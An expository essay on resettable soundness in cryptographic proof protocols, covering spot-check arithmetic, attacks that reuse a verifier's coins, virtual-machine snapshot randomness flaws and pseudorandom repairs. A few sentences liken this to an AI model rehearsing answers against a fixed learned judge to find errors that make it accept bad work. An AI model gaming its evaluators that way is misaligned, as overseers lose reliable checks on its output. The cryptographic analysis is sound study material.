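# Resettable soundness and provers that can rehearse against a copy of the verifier

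## What a verifier's random choices protect

Resettable soundness is a property that some cryptographic proof protocols have and many lack. In a proof protocol, a prover, who may be lying, tries to convince a verifier of a claim. The verifier decides whether to accept it by a known procedure that may use random choices. *Resettably-Sound Zero-Knowledge and its Applications* (Barak, Goldreich and colleagues, 2001) calls a protocol resettably sound if no prover can get a false claim accepted, even by resetting the verifier so that it reuses the same random choices across repeated runs. People who check AI models with a fixed learned judge have a related worry, because a model may get to try out answers on the judge beforehand. Why reuse matters depends on what the random choices do for the verifier.

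*The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1989) introduced the interactive proof as a generalisation of the written proof. The prover and verifier both see the claim and take turns sending messages. The prover has unlimited computing power, but the verifier must finish in time polynomial in the length of the claim, the usual formal standard for "feasible". The verifier also has a random tape, a string of random bits, called its coins, that it reads from left to right. A session is one run of the protocol, from its start until the verifier accepts or rejects or the run is abandoned.

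Such a protocol has to meet two conditions. Completeness means that an honest prover with a true claim gets it accepted with high probability. Soundness means that no prover can get a false claim accepted except with small probability. The soundness error is the highest probability with which any allowed prover can get a false claim accepted. Goldwasser and colleagues required the error probabilities for both conditions to fall below 1/n^k for every constant k, once the length n of the claim is large enough. *On Emulating Interactive Proofs with Public Coins* (Goldreich and Leshkowitz, 2016) uses looser bounds, under which the verifier accepts true claims with probability at least 2/3 and false ones with probability at most 1/3. The looser bounds make little difference, because a verifier can reduce the errors by repeating the session with new coins and going by the majority.

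A proof is sound against provers with unlimited computing power, while an argument is sound only against provers with feasible computing power. Many practical protocols are only arguments, often because they rely on a commitment, in which a party fixes a value without showing it and reveals it later. A commitment should hide the value and bind the sender to it, but no scheme does both perfectly against unlimited computing power. If the binding rests on a hard computation, a prover with enough computing power to do it can change the value after committing, and the protocol is not a proof.

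### Coins that the prover cannot foresee

A verifier in an interactive proof does not have to trust the prover or know what program it runs. As Goldwasser and colleagues observe, the verifier only needs to trust the randomness of its own coin tosses. Without coin tosses, interaction adds nothing, because a prover that knows the claim and the verifier's procedure can work out every question in advance and send all the answers in one message. Interactive proofs without verifier randomness therefore cover only the class NP, the claims that have a short certificate anyone can check quickly. With randomness, they cover all of PSPACE, the problems a computer can solve with a feasible amount of memory, which most researchers believe is a much larger class.

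Goldwasser and colleagues give an example in which soundness depends on hiding the verifier's coin tosses from the prover. Both parties are given a number x and a number y that shares no factor with it. The prover claims that y is not a square modulo x, meaning that no whole number squared leaves the same remainder as y on division by x. The verifier tosses n coins. For each coin it picks a random z and sends z² modulo x if the coin lands heads or z²·y modulo x if it lands tails, and the prover must say which of the two it received. If the claim is true, z² is a square modulo x and z²·y is not, so a powerful enough prover answers correctly every time. If the claim is false, y is itself a square, both kinds of message have the same distribution, and the prover can only guess. It gets all n answers right with probability 2^−n, about one in a million for n = 20. A prover that could see the coins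 would know every answer even when the claim is false, which would raise the soundness error to 1.

The verifier in that protocol keeps its coins private. László Babai independently proposed a version of interactive proofs, the Arthur–Merlin game, in which the verifier may send only its fresh coins. Cryptographers call such protocols public-coin. Goldwasser and Michael Sipser proved that every interactive proof has a public-coin counterpart with at most two extra rounds. Goldreich and Leshkowitz conclude that the verifier can ask random questions that hide nothing instead of clever questions that contain secrets.

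Just publishing the old coins would break the squares protocol, so the conversion also changes what the prover has to show. The prover must now establish that a large share of all possible coin strings would have led the original verifier to accept, and the verifier can test a claim about quantity with random questions. The order of events carries over from the private-coin case. A public coin works as a test because the verifier tosses it only after the prover has sent the message being tested.

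### A report with 10,000 claims

Ordinary spot checks rest on the same principle, and the arithmetic is simple. Suppose a report makes 10,000 claims, of which 100 are false, and the prover decides where the false ones go. The verifier has time to check 300. Assume it judges each claim it checks correctly and rejects the report if it finds even one false claim.

If the verifier draws its 300 positions at random after the report has arrived, the first false claim escapes with probability 9,700/10,000, the second then escapes with probability 9,699/9,999, and so on. The probability that all 100 false claims escape is about 4.7%. The prover can't improve its chances by rearranging the false claims, because a random sample is equally likely to miss any set of 100 positions. If the verifier had announced that it would check the first 300 claims, the same amount of work would have given it no protection.

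Storage audits use this arithmetic. In *Remote Data Checking Using Provable Data Possession*, by Ateniese, Burns and colleagues, a client (the verifier) has left a file with a server (the prover) and wants to check that the server still has it, without downloading it. If the server has corrupted 1% of a file of 10,000 blocks, checking 460 random blocks detects this with probability above 99%. The number of blocks needed hardly depends on the file's size, so 460 also suffice when 1% of a 4 GB file of a million blocks is corrupted.

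The client picks the blocks with the help of a pseudorandom function, which has a secret key and whose outputs look random to anyone without that key. To choose positions, it uses a close relative, a pseudorandom permutation, which shuffles a list. A 16-byte key is enough to determine the whole sample. Because the same key always gives the same sample, the client draws a fresh key for every challenge so that the server can't anticipate which blocks will come up. The key has to stay secret only until the client sends it to the server, which needs it to compute the answer.

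A prover might also prepare for every sample the verifier could draw. In one of the paper's schemes, the server returns, in effect, the sum of the requested blocks. A server that stored the sums for all possible samples could delete the file and still pass every audit. With 1,000 blocks and samples of 101 blocks, this attack is infeasible because it would take about 10^140 stored values, but it would be practical if the verifier chose among only a few hundred samples.

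A spot check of 300 of the 10,000 claims misses a single false one 97% of the time, and no way of choosing the 300 can change that. Ateniese and colleagues make such small lies harmless by having the client add redundancy with an error-correcting code before storage, 12 extra blocks for every 128. Damage to a few blocks can then be repaired, so a server must corrupt many to destroy data. For a file of 128,000 blocks and audits of 1,188 blocks, their analysis and simulations put the chance that a server destroys data undetected below 10^−10, however many blocks it corrupts.

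The scheme must hide which blocks belong to the same group, since a server that knew could ruin the file by deleting 13 blocks from one group. The client hides the grouping with secret keys that stay the same for the life of the file. Reusing these keys is safe because the audits sample at random from the whole encoded file, so neither the challenges nor the verdicts depend on the grouping. A fixed sample lacks this protection because the verdict depends directly on which blocks it contains.

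### Five kinds of access

The 4.7% figure assumes that the prover gets one attempt. If rejection carries no penalty, the prover can resubmit the same report, and the verifier draws a fresh sample each time, then the chance that at least one of 50 attempts passes is 1 − (1 − 0.047)^50, or about 91%. The verifier can compensate by checking more claims, because the soundness error grows at most in proportion to the number of attempts. If it checks about 1,290 claims instead of 300, a single attempt passes about once in a million, and the chance that any of 50 attempts passes is at most 1 in 20,000. An error below every 1/n^k, as in the original definition, stays negligible under any feasible number of fresh retries.

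A reset restarts the verifier with the same coins, so it checks the same hidden sample each time instead of drawing a new one. If the prover moves its 100 false claims to new random positions after each rejection, it needs about 21 rearrangements on average before one passes, and that version then passes every time.

The prover can do better by adding false claims in batches. It makes 33 claims false and changes which 33 until a version passes, which takes fewer than three trials on average. It then keeps those 33 and adds another batch in the same way, reaching 100 false claims in about eight trials. This works because the verifier checks the same sample every time, so false claims that pass once will pass again. If the verifier drew a fresh sample for each trial, the method would be useless, because a pass would reveal nothing about the next sample.

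Checking more positions helps little if the positions stay fixed. With 1,290 fixed positions instead of 300, random rearrangement would take about a million trials, but a prover that adds its lies seven at a time still reaches 100 lies in about 40 trials. The ordinary soundness error is therefore a poor measure of security when the verifier reuses its coins.

The prover can find the whole sample by starting from a version that passes and falsifying one more claim at a time. The verifier rejects exactly when it checks that position. After at most 9,900 trials, the prover knows all 300 checked positions and can make the other 9,700 claims false. This assumes that the verifier answers only "accept" or "reject". If it also lists the claims that failed, a single report in which every claim is false reveals the entire sample.

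A prover that knows the sample from the start doesn't need to search, and can pass on its first attempt with up to 9,700 false claims. This is true whether the prover stole the random tape or the verifier computed its sample by a public rule from something the prover already had.

The last kind of access, a private copy of the verifier, is harmless in this example. The copy follows the same procedure but draws a different sample, and the live verifier draws its own only after the prover's single live submission. The prover can run the copy a million times and revise the report until the copy always accepts it, but the live sample is independent of that work, so a report with 100 false claims still has a 4.7% chance of passing. The live verifier could also draw its sample earlier, as long as the prover learned nothing about it before submitting. One safe way to do this is to seal the sample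 in a commitment that hides it.

| Access | Sample used by the live verifier | What the prover can do | Outcome with 100 false claims, 300 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | Drawn after submission | Submit once | Passes with probability 4.7% |
| Fresh retries | New sample for each attempt | Submit 50 times | At least one attempt passes with probability 91% |
| Fixed hidden sample | Same sample every time, unknown to the prover | Submit, see the verdict, revise, submit again | Passes after about 21 random rearrangements, or about 8 trials in batches, and then always; further trials reveal the unchecked positions |
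| Known sample | Known to the prover before submission | Put the false claims where nobody looks | First attempt passes, with up to 9,700 false claims |
| Separate copy | Drawn after submission, independent of the copy's sample | Rehearse on the copy without limit, then submit once | Passes with probability 4.7% |

The table shows which kinds of rehearsal destroy soundness for a verifier whose only weakness is that it cannot check everything. In an interactive protocol, the verifier's random choices also shape its questions over several rounds, and a prover that can reset the verifier to an earlier point may learn how it will respond before settling on a message. Some verifiers, including learned judges of AI outputs, can also examine a bad claim and accept it. The copy and the live verifier may well share such an error, in which case checking a fresh sample gives no protection against a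 prover that found the error in rehearsal.

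## How a prover cheats by resetting the verifier

A reset does the most damage when the verifier contributes only its coins to the session. Manuel Blum's protocol for proving that a directed graph has a Hamiltonian cycle is an example. A directed graph is a set of points, called vertices, with arrows between some of them. A Hamiltonian cycle is a route along the arrows that visits every vertex exactly once and ends where it began. Anyone can check such a route quickly, but nobody knows a fast general way to find one in a large graph. Blum's protocol lets a prover that knows a cycle convince the verifier that one exists without revealing it.

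### A challenge read from a fixed tape

As Barak and colleagues set it out, a single copy of the protocol runs like this:

1. The prover renames the n vertices at random and writes the renamed graph as an n-by-n table, with a 1 where there is an arrow and a 0 where there is none. It sends a separate commitment to each entry.
2. The verifier tosses one coin and sends the result, 0 or 1, as its challenge.
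3. On a 0, the prover opens every commitment and reveals the renaming, and the verifier checks that the table is a correct copy of the graph. On a 1, the prover opens only the n entries that make up its cycle, and the verifier checks that they are all 1 and form a single cycle through every vertex.

Suppose the graph has no Hamiltonian cycle. The commitments are perfectly binding, so the prover cannot change the table after the first message. If the table is a correct copy of the graph, it contains no cycle, and the prover fails if the challenge is 1. If the table contains a cycle, it is not a correct copy, and the prover fails if the challenge is 0. The prover can therefore answer at most one of the two challenges with any given table, and has to guess which one will come.

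To make guessing very unlikely to succeed, the parties can run 128 copies of the protocol in parallel. The prover sends 128 tables at once, the verifier replies with 128 coins, and the prover must answer correctly in every copy. If the claim is false, the prover can correctly answer at most one of the 2^128 possible challenges, whatever the tables contain, so the soundness error is 2^−128, or about 3 in 10^39.

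Suppose the verifier reads those 128 coins from a tape that stays the same after a reset. The prover starts a session, sends arbitrary commitments, reads the challenge and abandons the session. It then resets the verifier and starts a second session. For each 0 in the challenge, it commits to a correct copy of the graph, and for each 1, it commits to a table with an invented cycle. The verifier reads the same coins and sends the same challenge. The prover opens its commitments as an honest prover would, and the verifier always accepts.

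Running more copies doesn't help, because the prover can read 1,000 coins off a fixed tape as easily as 128. Better commitments don't help either, since the prover only opens them to the values it put there. The attack also takes no hard computation, so under resets the protocol is not even sound as an argument. The attack works because the prover has already seen the challenge when it sends its final tables. Cryptographers fix this by having the verifier compute the challenge from the prover's tables with a pseudorandom function, so that new tables get a new challenge.

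### Hidden bits and the verdicts that reveal them

A verifier with private coins doesn't reveal its random tape so directly. The textbook example is a proof that two graphs are not isomorphic, which cryptographers usually credit to *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity*, by Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson. Two graphs are isomorphic if renaming the vertices of one can turn it into the other. In each round, the verifier secretly picks one of the two graphs, renames its vertices at random and sends the result. The prover must then say which graph it came from.

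This proof relies on hidden coins, as Katz notes in *Lecture 17*, and so does the squares protocol of Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff. In both, a prover with a false claim can only guess each answer. If the parties play 40 rounds and the verifier rejects at the first wrong answer, a false claim survives with probability 2^−40, about one in a trillion.

On a fixed tape, the verifier picks the same graph and renames its vertices the same way in round 1 of every session, and likewise in each later round. The prover guesses in round 1 and, if the verifier continues, guesses again in round 2. If the verifier rejects the first guess, the prover resets it, gives the other answer, which must be right, and moves on to guess in round 2. It treats later rounds the same way. Each of the 40 rounds can cause at most one rejection, so the prover succeeds by the 41st session at the latest. On average half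 the guesses are right, so it can expect to need about 21 sessions. The prover never learns how the two graphs correspond, and its only work is keeping a list of correct answers.

This is quick because the verifier gives a verdict after each round. If it instead played all 40 rounds and said only "accept" or "reject" at the end, a failed session would rule out just one of the 2^40 possible strings of answers. The prover learns nothing about the hidden bits from the messages, so it would have to try about 550 billion strings on average. At a thousand sessions a second, that would take about 17 years. Forty rounds would leave little safety margin against an attacker with many machines, but 128 rounds would make the search infeasible.

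The shortcut works again if the verifier's final verdict includes how many of the 40 answers were right. The prover names the first graph in every round and notes the score. It then repeats the session with one answer changed, and the score goes up or down by one, which reveals the verifier's bit for that round. After doing this for 39 of the rounds, the prover can work out the last bit from the original score, so it succeeds in session 41.

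Revealing only the final verdict protects the verifier only while the prover keeps to the same two graphs. A prover that can change the claim without changing the verifier's tape can start with an easy pair of the same size, such as a graph with no edges and a graph with every possible edge. Both stay recognizable however their vertices are renamed, so the prover can see which graph the verifier picked in each round. It then resets the verifier, presents the isomorphic pair and repeats the 40 answers it has just learned. The attack takes two sessions, provided the verifier takes its hidden bits from the same places on the tape whatever the graphs are. A definition of security that fixed the claim in advance would miss this attack, because the prover learns the answers in an honest session on a different, true claim.

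### What counts as a resetting attack

The definition that Barak and colleagues give covers this attack, because the prover chooses its claims as it goes. For claims of n bits, a resetting attack has two steps:

1. A random process picks t tapes, r₁ to r_t, and fixes them, where t is polynomial in n. With the tape r_j in place, the verifier is a deterministic function V(x, r_j, α). The claim x and the messages α that it has received so far determine what it does next.
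2. The prover runs any polynomial number of sessions. For each one it picks a claim x and a tape number j, and it may base both choices, and every message it sends, on everything it saw in earlier sessions.

The protocol is resettably sound if, for every such attack, the probability that the verifier accepts a false claim in at least one session is negligible. For a resettably sound argument, only attacks by provers of polynomial size count. The attacker needs only one success, so the prover in the graph protocol wins even if its first 40 sessions fail.

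A verifier could meet this condition by rejecting everything, so the definition also requires completeness under attack. If the attacker follows the honest prover's instructions in some session on a true claim, the verifier may reject only with negligible probability. The attacker chooses the true claims here too, so an honest user should get a true claim accepted even if somebody picked it after studying the verifier's tape at length.

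The prover resets the verifier by starting a new session on the same tape and repeating its old messages, since the definition includes no explicit reset command. The verifier keeps no state from other sessions, so it repeats its old replies. The prover then sends a different message at the point it wants to change. It can return this way to any moment of any earlier session and continue differently, which Barak and colleagues describe as effectively rewinding the verifier.

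The prover must finish or abandon one session before it opens the next. An attacker on a network could instead interleave sessions, keeping many open and choosing its message in one according to a reply in another. The restriction does not weaken the prover, because interleaving adds nothing when the tapes are fixed. Canetti, Goldreich and colleagues (2000) proved this in *Resettable Zero-Knowledge* for the case in which the verifier attacks the prover, and Barak and colleagues observe that the argument carries over to soundness.

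The proof shows how an attacker that runs one session at a time can imitate one that interleaves several. Suppose the interleaving attacker sends three messages in one session, switches to another, then returns to send a fourth. The sequential attacker opens a new session on the same random tape and resends the first three messages. It gets the same three replies, sends the fourth message, reads the answer and abandons the session. It does this for every message, so s interleaved sessions with r exchanges each become at most r·s sequential ones. For example, ten interleaved sessions with 40 exchanges each become at most 400 sequential sessions.

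The imitation is exact, and using r times as many sessions makes no difference under a definition that allows any polynomial number of them, though it could matter for a physical device that permits only a few dozen restarts. The argument requires the verifier's random tape to stay fixed. If the verifier drew new coins for each session, resending the old messages would bring new replies, and the sequential attacker could not return to the point it had reached.

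### From resettable provers to resettable verifiers

Cryptographers first studied resets as a threat to provers. A proof is zero-knowledge if the verifier learns nothing from it except that the claim is true. The prover also has to toss coins to keep its secret, and Canetti and colleagues asked what happens if a dishonest verifier can make it reuse the same coins. They found that every zero-knowledge proof then known was trivial to break this way.

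In one example, the prover claims that a number z is a square modulo n, and its secret is a root x, a number whose square leaves the same remainder as z when divided by n. It picks a random r and sends r² modulo n. The verifier sends a bit, and the prover returns r if the bit is 0 and x·r modulo n if it is 1. Either answer alone looks random, but dividing the second by the first modulo n gives x. For example, if n = 77, z = 23, x = 10 and r = 4, a verifier that gets both answers for the same r receives 4 and 40, and finds the root 10. Real protocols use numbers hundreds of digits long, but the division is still easy. Blum's protocol fails for the same reason. A verifier that resets the prover can send both challenges for the same table, learn the renaming from one answer and the cycle from the other, and recover the cycle in the original graph.

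Canetti and colleagues also showed that using one tape for several inputs can give the attacker more power. They constructed an artificial prover that prints the beginning of its random tape on half of all inputs and, on the other half, reveals a secret to anyone who can recite that beginning. An attacker limited to a single input gains nothing from resetting this prover, but an attacker with an input from each half can learn the beginning of the tape from one and use it to get the secret from the other. The easy pair of graphs has the same role in the attack on the verifier of the non-isomorphism proof. Canetti and colleagues required the list of inputs to be fixed before the attack began, a restriction that Barak and colleagues removed.

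Cryptographers already back up the verifier when they prove that a protocol is zero-knowledge. To show that the verifier learns nothing, they write a simulator, a program that produces convincing transcripts of the session without knowing the prover's secret. *On Concurrent and Resettable Zero-Knowledge Proofs for NP*, by Kilian, Petrank and Richardson, explains how a simulator can do this with no more computing power than the verifier. The simulator controls the verifier's coins, so it can rerun the verifier from the start and try different messages. This is harmless in a thought experiment, but a prover that can reset a live verifier can do the same during a real session.

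Micali and Reyzin (2001), in *Soundness in the Public-Key Model*, distinguished four kinds of soundness by what they let a cheating prover do:

- One-time soundness allows one session for each claim.
- Sequential soundness allows many sessions, one after another.
- Concurrent soundness allows many sessions at once.
- Resettable soundness allows the prover to reset the verifier to the same random tape as well.

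Each notion implies the ones before it. Micali and Reyzin worked in a setting where every verifier registers a public key in advance and keeps the matching secret key across sessions. In this setting, as Barak and colleagues report, the four notions differ, and the existing protocols that protected a resettable prover turned out to be unsound when the verifier was resettable instead.

Without long-lived keys, most of the soundness notions in the hierarchy become equivalent. If a verifier draws fresh coins for every session, nothing links one session to another, so a cheating prover could play the verifier's part in all the other sessions by itself. Running many sessions, sequentially or concurrently, then helps the prover no more than fresh retries do. Resets can help it more because they make the sessions share coins. Barak and colleagues defined resettable soundness in this keyless setting.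 Goyal and Maji note in *Stateless Cryptographic Protocols* that Micali and Reyzin had not considered this setting.

### Smart cards, stateless servers and snapshots

In 2000, the practical concern was smart cards. Canetti and colleagues point out that an ordinary card has no power supply of its own, so anyone who holds it can reset it by disconnecting and reconnecting the power, unless it has rewritable, tamper-proof memory that survives a power cut. Cards typically identified their owners by proving knowledge of a secret, and such proofs cannot stay zero-knowledge under resets on the standard definition of knowledge. Bellare and co-authors studied the consequences for identification, considering an attacker that returns the prover to an earlier state, keeps its random coins the same and later tries to impersonate it.

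In these examples the card is the prover, but a device acting as the verifier can lose its state in the same way. A second motive, from Barak and colleagues, is that many devices cannot generate fresh coins when needed, or would use too many resources doing so. A manufacturer might then load one random tape at the factory and let the device reuse it.

Some parties are resettable by design. A server that keeps a record of every open session can run out of memory when an attacker opens thousands and abandons them, which is one reason engineers like stateless protocols. A stateless party computes each reply from the incoming message alone, using a fixed function. If that function includes fixed coins, an attacker can rewind the party without physical access by sending an old message again. Goyal and Maji use this connection in the other direction, turning a protocol that stays secure when its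 parties can be reset into one whose parties keep no state.

Virtual machines made resets possible on ordinary computers. A virtual machine is a simulated computer that runs as a program on a real one. Its owner can save a snapshot of its entire state, including active memory, and resume from that snapshot repeatedly. *When Good Randomness Goes Bad* (Ristenpart and Yilek, 2010) showed that popular software repeated its random choices when resumed from the same snapshot.

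Ristenpart and Yilek first tested web browsers. To open an encrypted connection, the browser chose a random secret and sent it to the website, and both sides derived their keys from it. They loaded a browser in a virtual machine, took a snapshot and visited one server, then restored the snapshot and visited a different server. Firefox sent both servers the same secret in all three trials, on Windows and on Ubuntu, unless the user had moved the mouse by about 100 pixels before connecting. The operator of one site could therefore have worked out the keys for a visit to the other. Security experts were then recommending that people browse inside a virtual machine and go back to a clean snapshot afterwards, which put users who followed the advice at risk.

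The attack on the Apache web server targeted its long-term signing key. Apache signed part of each new connection with DSA, a scheme that needs a new random number for every signature. Two signatures that use the same random number on different messages give two equations in two unknowns, so anyone who sees both can solve for the key. Before each connection, Apache mixed new material into its random generator, mainly the time in seconds and a process number. To get the same random number again, the attacker therefore had to connect at the same second on the virtual machine's clock after each restore. A script that tried every tenth of a second often succeeded.

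Ristenpart and Yilek restored the server five times in each configuration and compared all ten pairs of runs. With VirtualBox, both runs in every pair used the same random number in a signature, whether or not the physical host had been rebooted between runs. The virtual machine synchronised its clock after a restore, but only once the web server had begun to answer. With VMware, the number repeated in zero to six of the ten pairs, depending on the clock settings and whether the host had been rebooted.

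The trials were few, the software is long out of date, and neither the browser nor the web server was checking a proof. The attacker also had to know roughly when the restore took place. But the same mechanism applies to verifiers. Programs generate their random coins early and store them, or add too little fresh randomness, and a snapshot preserves whatever they have stored.

Asking the operating system for new coins after each restore may not be enough, because the snapshot also contains the state of the system's random generator. *Not-So-Random Numbers in Virtualized Linux and the Whirlwind RNG* (2014) describes cases in which the Linux generator produced the same bits every time the machine resumed from the same snapshot. Ristenpart and Yilek suggested connecting virtual machines to a hardware generator or some other outside source, which a restore does not reset.

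## Deriving the verifier's coins from the conversation

A hardware generator helps only the verifiers that have one. Barak and colleagues showed that a verifier can manage without fresh coins if it holds one secret key and the protocol has the right form. They start from a public-coin protocol with a constant number of rounds, where a round is a message from the prover followed by a random challenge from the verifier. The repaired verifier works like this:

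1. It draws a random key once. The key is its entire random tape.
2. When a challenge is due, it applies a pseudorandom function with that key to the claim and everything said so far in the session, and sends the result.
3. At the end, it accepts or rejects by the same rule as the original verifier.

A reset brings back the same key, so the same conversation always leads to the same challenge. If the prover changes a message, it gets a new challenge that it could not have predicted, and all later challenges change too.

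Deriving the coins this way stops the attack on Blum's protocol with 128 parallel copies. The prover can still read the challenge, reset the verifier and send tables prepared for that challenge. But the verifier then derives a new challenge from the new tables, which matches the old one with probability 2^−128. If the prover resends the original tables, it gets the old challenge again, but it committed to those tables before it knew the challenge.

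An honest prover is unaffected, because it can answer any challenge and the derived challenges look like coin tosses to anyone without the key. If the original protocol was zero-knowledge, so is the repaired one, because zero-knowledge protects the prover against every feasible verifier, however that verifier chooses its messages. Canetti and colleagues had already applied the same technique to a resettable prover, which derived its coins from the verifier's first message.

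Suppose the verifier checking the report with 10,000 claims uses its key to derive the sample of positions from the report itself. If the prover changes even one claim, it faces a new sample, so it can't add false claims in batches or find the checked positions one by one. It can only submit whole reports and hope that one passes, as it could with fresh retries.

### Turning a resetting prover into an ordinary one

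To prove that the repair works, Barak and colleagues show that any prover that cheats the repaired verifier by resetting it can be used to build one that cheats the original verifier without resets. The original protocol is sound, so the second prover can rarely succeed, and this limits how often the first one can.

The proof begins by replacing the pseudorandom function with a truly random one. The verifier then tosses new coins for each conversation it has not seen before and records them for reuse if the same conversation recurs. If a resetting prover succeeded noticeably more often against the original verifier than against this one, the original function would not be pseudorandom, because we could distinguish it from a random one by running the prover against each verifier and counting its successes.

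Successes are hard to count because a success is an accepted claim that is false, and the prover chooses its claims as it goes. It may choose a large graph without anyone being able to tell whether the graph contains a Hamiltonian cycle. Barak and colleagues therefore require the original protocol to be an argument of knowledge, which means that a program called an extractor can recover a certificate for the claim from any prover that convinces the verifier. In Blum's protocol, the extractor runs the prover repeatedly until it has answers to two different challenges for the same tables, then recovers the cycle from those answers as a resetting verifier would.

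An extractor lets the test check for certificates instead of deciding whether claims are true. When the verifier's coins come from a truly random function, the test finds a certificate for every accepted claim, except with negligible probability. If accepted claims without certificates were noticeably more common with the pseudorandom function, the test could tell the two functions apart. Otherwise, the accepted claims have certificates with the pseudorandom function too, and are therefore true. The extractor is unnecessary if one false claim is fixed before the attack, because the test then only has to check whether the verifier accepts that claim.

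Next, an ordinary prover runs the resetting prover as a subroutine and plays the part of the imaginary verifier. The ordinary prover gets a single session with the original verifier and cannot reset it. It answers each new conversation from the resetting prover with fresh coin tosses, which are all a public-coin verifier would send. When the resetting prover repeats a conversation, the ordinary prover repeats the recorded reply.

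To cheat the real verifier, the ordinary prover has to send it the messages of the successful session before knowing which session that will be, so it guesses. If the resetting prover sends at most m messages and the protocol has c rounds, the ordinary prover picks c numbers between 1 and m at random before it starts. It forwards the messages with those numbers to the real verifier and passes the real verifier's challenges back to the resetting prover.

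Suppose a protocol has two rounds and the resetting prover sends four messages. It opens a session with message A, follows it with B, and abandons the session after seeing the challenge. It then resets the verifier, sends A again, follows it with C, and goes on to complete an accepted session. The ordinary prover must have picked messages 1 and 4 to forward. Message 3 is also A, but the ordinary prover has already fixed the reply to A by then, so it has to forward A the first time. The final message, sent after the last challenge, such as the openings in Blum's protocol, needs no guess, because the ordinary prover can check for itself whether that message completes an accepted session and forward it only if it does.

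The real challenges and the invented ones have the same distribution, so the resetting prover's behavior does not depend on which messages the ordinary prover forwards. The guess is therefore right with probability at least 1/m^c, whatever the resetting prover does. If the resetting prover succeeds with probability p, the ordinary one succeeds with probability at least p/m^c. This cannot exceed the original soundness error, so p is at most m^c times that error, plus a negligible amount for the switch between the two functions. *On the Composition of Public-Coin Zero-Knowledge Protocols* (Pass, Tseng and Wikström, 2011) traces this guessing argument to earlier work by Oded Goldreich and Hugo Krawczyk.

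### How much security the factor costs

If a protocol has two rounds and a soundness error of 2^−80, a resetting prover that sends 1,000 messages can raise the error by a factor of at most 1,000², or one million, to about 8 × 10^−19. With 1,000 fresh sessions instead of resets, the error would rise at most a thousandfold, to about 8 × 10^−22.

The bound can be halved to about 4 × 10^−19. The first message of a session always comes before the second, so the ordinary prover can guess from only the 499,500 pairs in that order.

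An actual attack can come close to this. Suppose each round has a 40-bit challenge, and a prover with a false claim can answer only one challenge in each round. It tries 500 different first messages to get a challenge it can answer, then does the same with 500 different second messages. Repeated messages don't count, since they bring no new challenges. The attack succeeds with probability about (500/2^40)², or 2 × 10^−19, which is half the tighter bound. If the protocol had a single round with an 80-bit challenge, the same 1,000 messages would succeed with probability 8 × 10^−22. The two protocols have the same soundness error in an ordinary session, but with resets the attack is about 250 times more likely to succeed against the two-round one.

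The factor amounts to a number of bits lost in each round. If an attacker can send 2^40 messages, about a trillion, each round loses 40 bits. To keep the error below 2^−80 over two rounds, the original protocol would need an error of 2^−160.

### Forty rounds of one bit

For a constant number of rounds, m^c grows only polynomially, so a negligible error stays negligible. If the number of rounds grows with the length of the claim, m^c outgrows every polynomial, so the argument fails and the protocol may fail too.

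Suppose the parties run 40 copies of Blum's protocol one after another, each with a one-bit challenge. In an ordinary session, a prover with a false claim has to guess every bit, so the soundness error is 2^−40. Now suppose the verifier uses its secret key to derive each bit from the conversation so far.

The prover sends a table prepared for challenge 0. If the verifier sends 0, the prover opens the table and goes on to the next round. If the verifier sends 1, the prover resets the verifier, repeats the conversation up to that round and sends another table prepared for 0, with new commitments. The verifier's new bit is again 0 with probability one half. Each round takes two tables on average, so the prover gets through all 40 rounds and wins after about 80 tables, and 100 are enough about 98% of the time.

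The prover doesn't need to break the pseudorandom function or predict any of its output here. There are only two possible challenges, so the prover can try different messages until it gets the one it wants. For 80 messages and 40 rounds, the general bound on its probability of success is about 10^64, which is vacuous because a probability can't exceed 1.

Short challenges contribute to the problem as much as the number of rounds does. If each of the 40 rounds contained 128 parallel copies, the error in an ordinary session would be 2^−5120. Trying a trillion messages would raise the bound by a factor of about 2^1600, to 2^−3520. This calculation works because Blum's protocol is a proof when its commitments are perfectly binding. The soundness of an argument also depends on some computation being hard, and repetition doesn't make that computation harder, so the argument's error may never become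 small enough to offset the factor.

Pass and colleagues showed that parallel repetition can also repair public-coin arguments with many rounds. For an argument with negligible error, k rounds and a claim of n bits, k² log² n parallel copies are enough to make it resettably sound for a fixed claim, provided the verifier derives its challenges with a pseudorandom function. If the prover can choose its claims during the attack, the original protocol must again be an argument of knowledge. For 40 rounds and claims of 1,000 bits, the formula gives about 160,000 copies with logarithms to base 2, but this only indicates the scale because the theorem concerns large inputs.

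The ordinary prover picks one of the parallel copies at random, plays only that copy with the real verifier and invents the challenges in all the others. Before it forwards a message, it runs the resetting prover ahead several times to estimate how likely that message is to end up in the successful session. After forwarding the message, it reruns the resetting prover with new invented challenges until it finds a continuation that keeps the message. It can't redraw the real verifier's challenges, but with enough parallel copies, having fixed challenges in one of them barely changes the chance of success.

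Pass and colleagues also describe a zero-knowledge protocol that, with its parameter set to 40, has 128,000 rounds in which the prover commits to a bit and the verifier answers with a random one. The prover then shows that either its claim is true or it matched the verifier's bit at least 64,800 times. The expected number of matches by luck is 64,000, and Pass and colleagues show that the chance of reaching 64,800 is at most about 1 in 22,000. The simulator gets the extra matches by rewinding the verifier and retrying rounds. If the verifier derived its bits from the conversation, a resetting prover could get them the same way and convince the verifier of a false claim.

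*Interactive Oracle Proofs* introduced an attack related to resetting, called state restoration, in which the prover returns the verifier to an earlier state and the verifier continues with new coins. Holmgren (2019) proved in *On Round-By-Round Soundness and State Restoration Attacks* that soundness against this attack is equivalent to round-by-round soundness. Roughly, a protocol has this property if a prover with a false claim starts in a losing position and, whatever message the prover sends, the next challenge has a negligible chance of moving the prover out of it. Suppose that chance is at most e and the verifier derives its coins by applying a random function to the conversation. Then a prover that sends m new messages succeeds with probability at most m·e, however many rounds there are. In the protocol with one-bit challenges, a prover can win a single round half the time, so the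 property gives no useful bound.

### Hidden coins and leaked keys

The proof also requires the verifier's coins to be public. A private-coin verifier may compute its first message from coins that it reuses later. Once the ordinary prover has passed such a message to the resetting prover, the resetting prover can explore several continuations. To answer each one as the real verifier would, the ordinary prover needs coins consistent with the first message. Barak and colleagues point out that finding them may require inverting a one-way function.

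When the soundness proof fails, the protocol can fail too, as the interactive proof that two graphs are not isomorphic shows. Suppose the verifier derives its hidden choice of graph in each round from the conversation before that round. The prover answers after that choice is made, so changing the answer does not change the choice. A resetting prover can therefore correct its wrong guesses one round at a time, as it could against a fixed tape.

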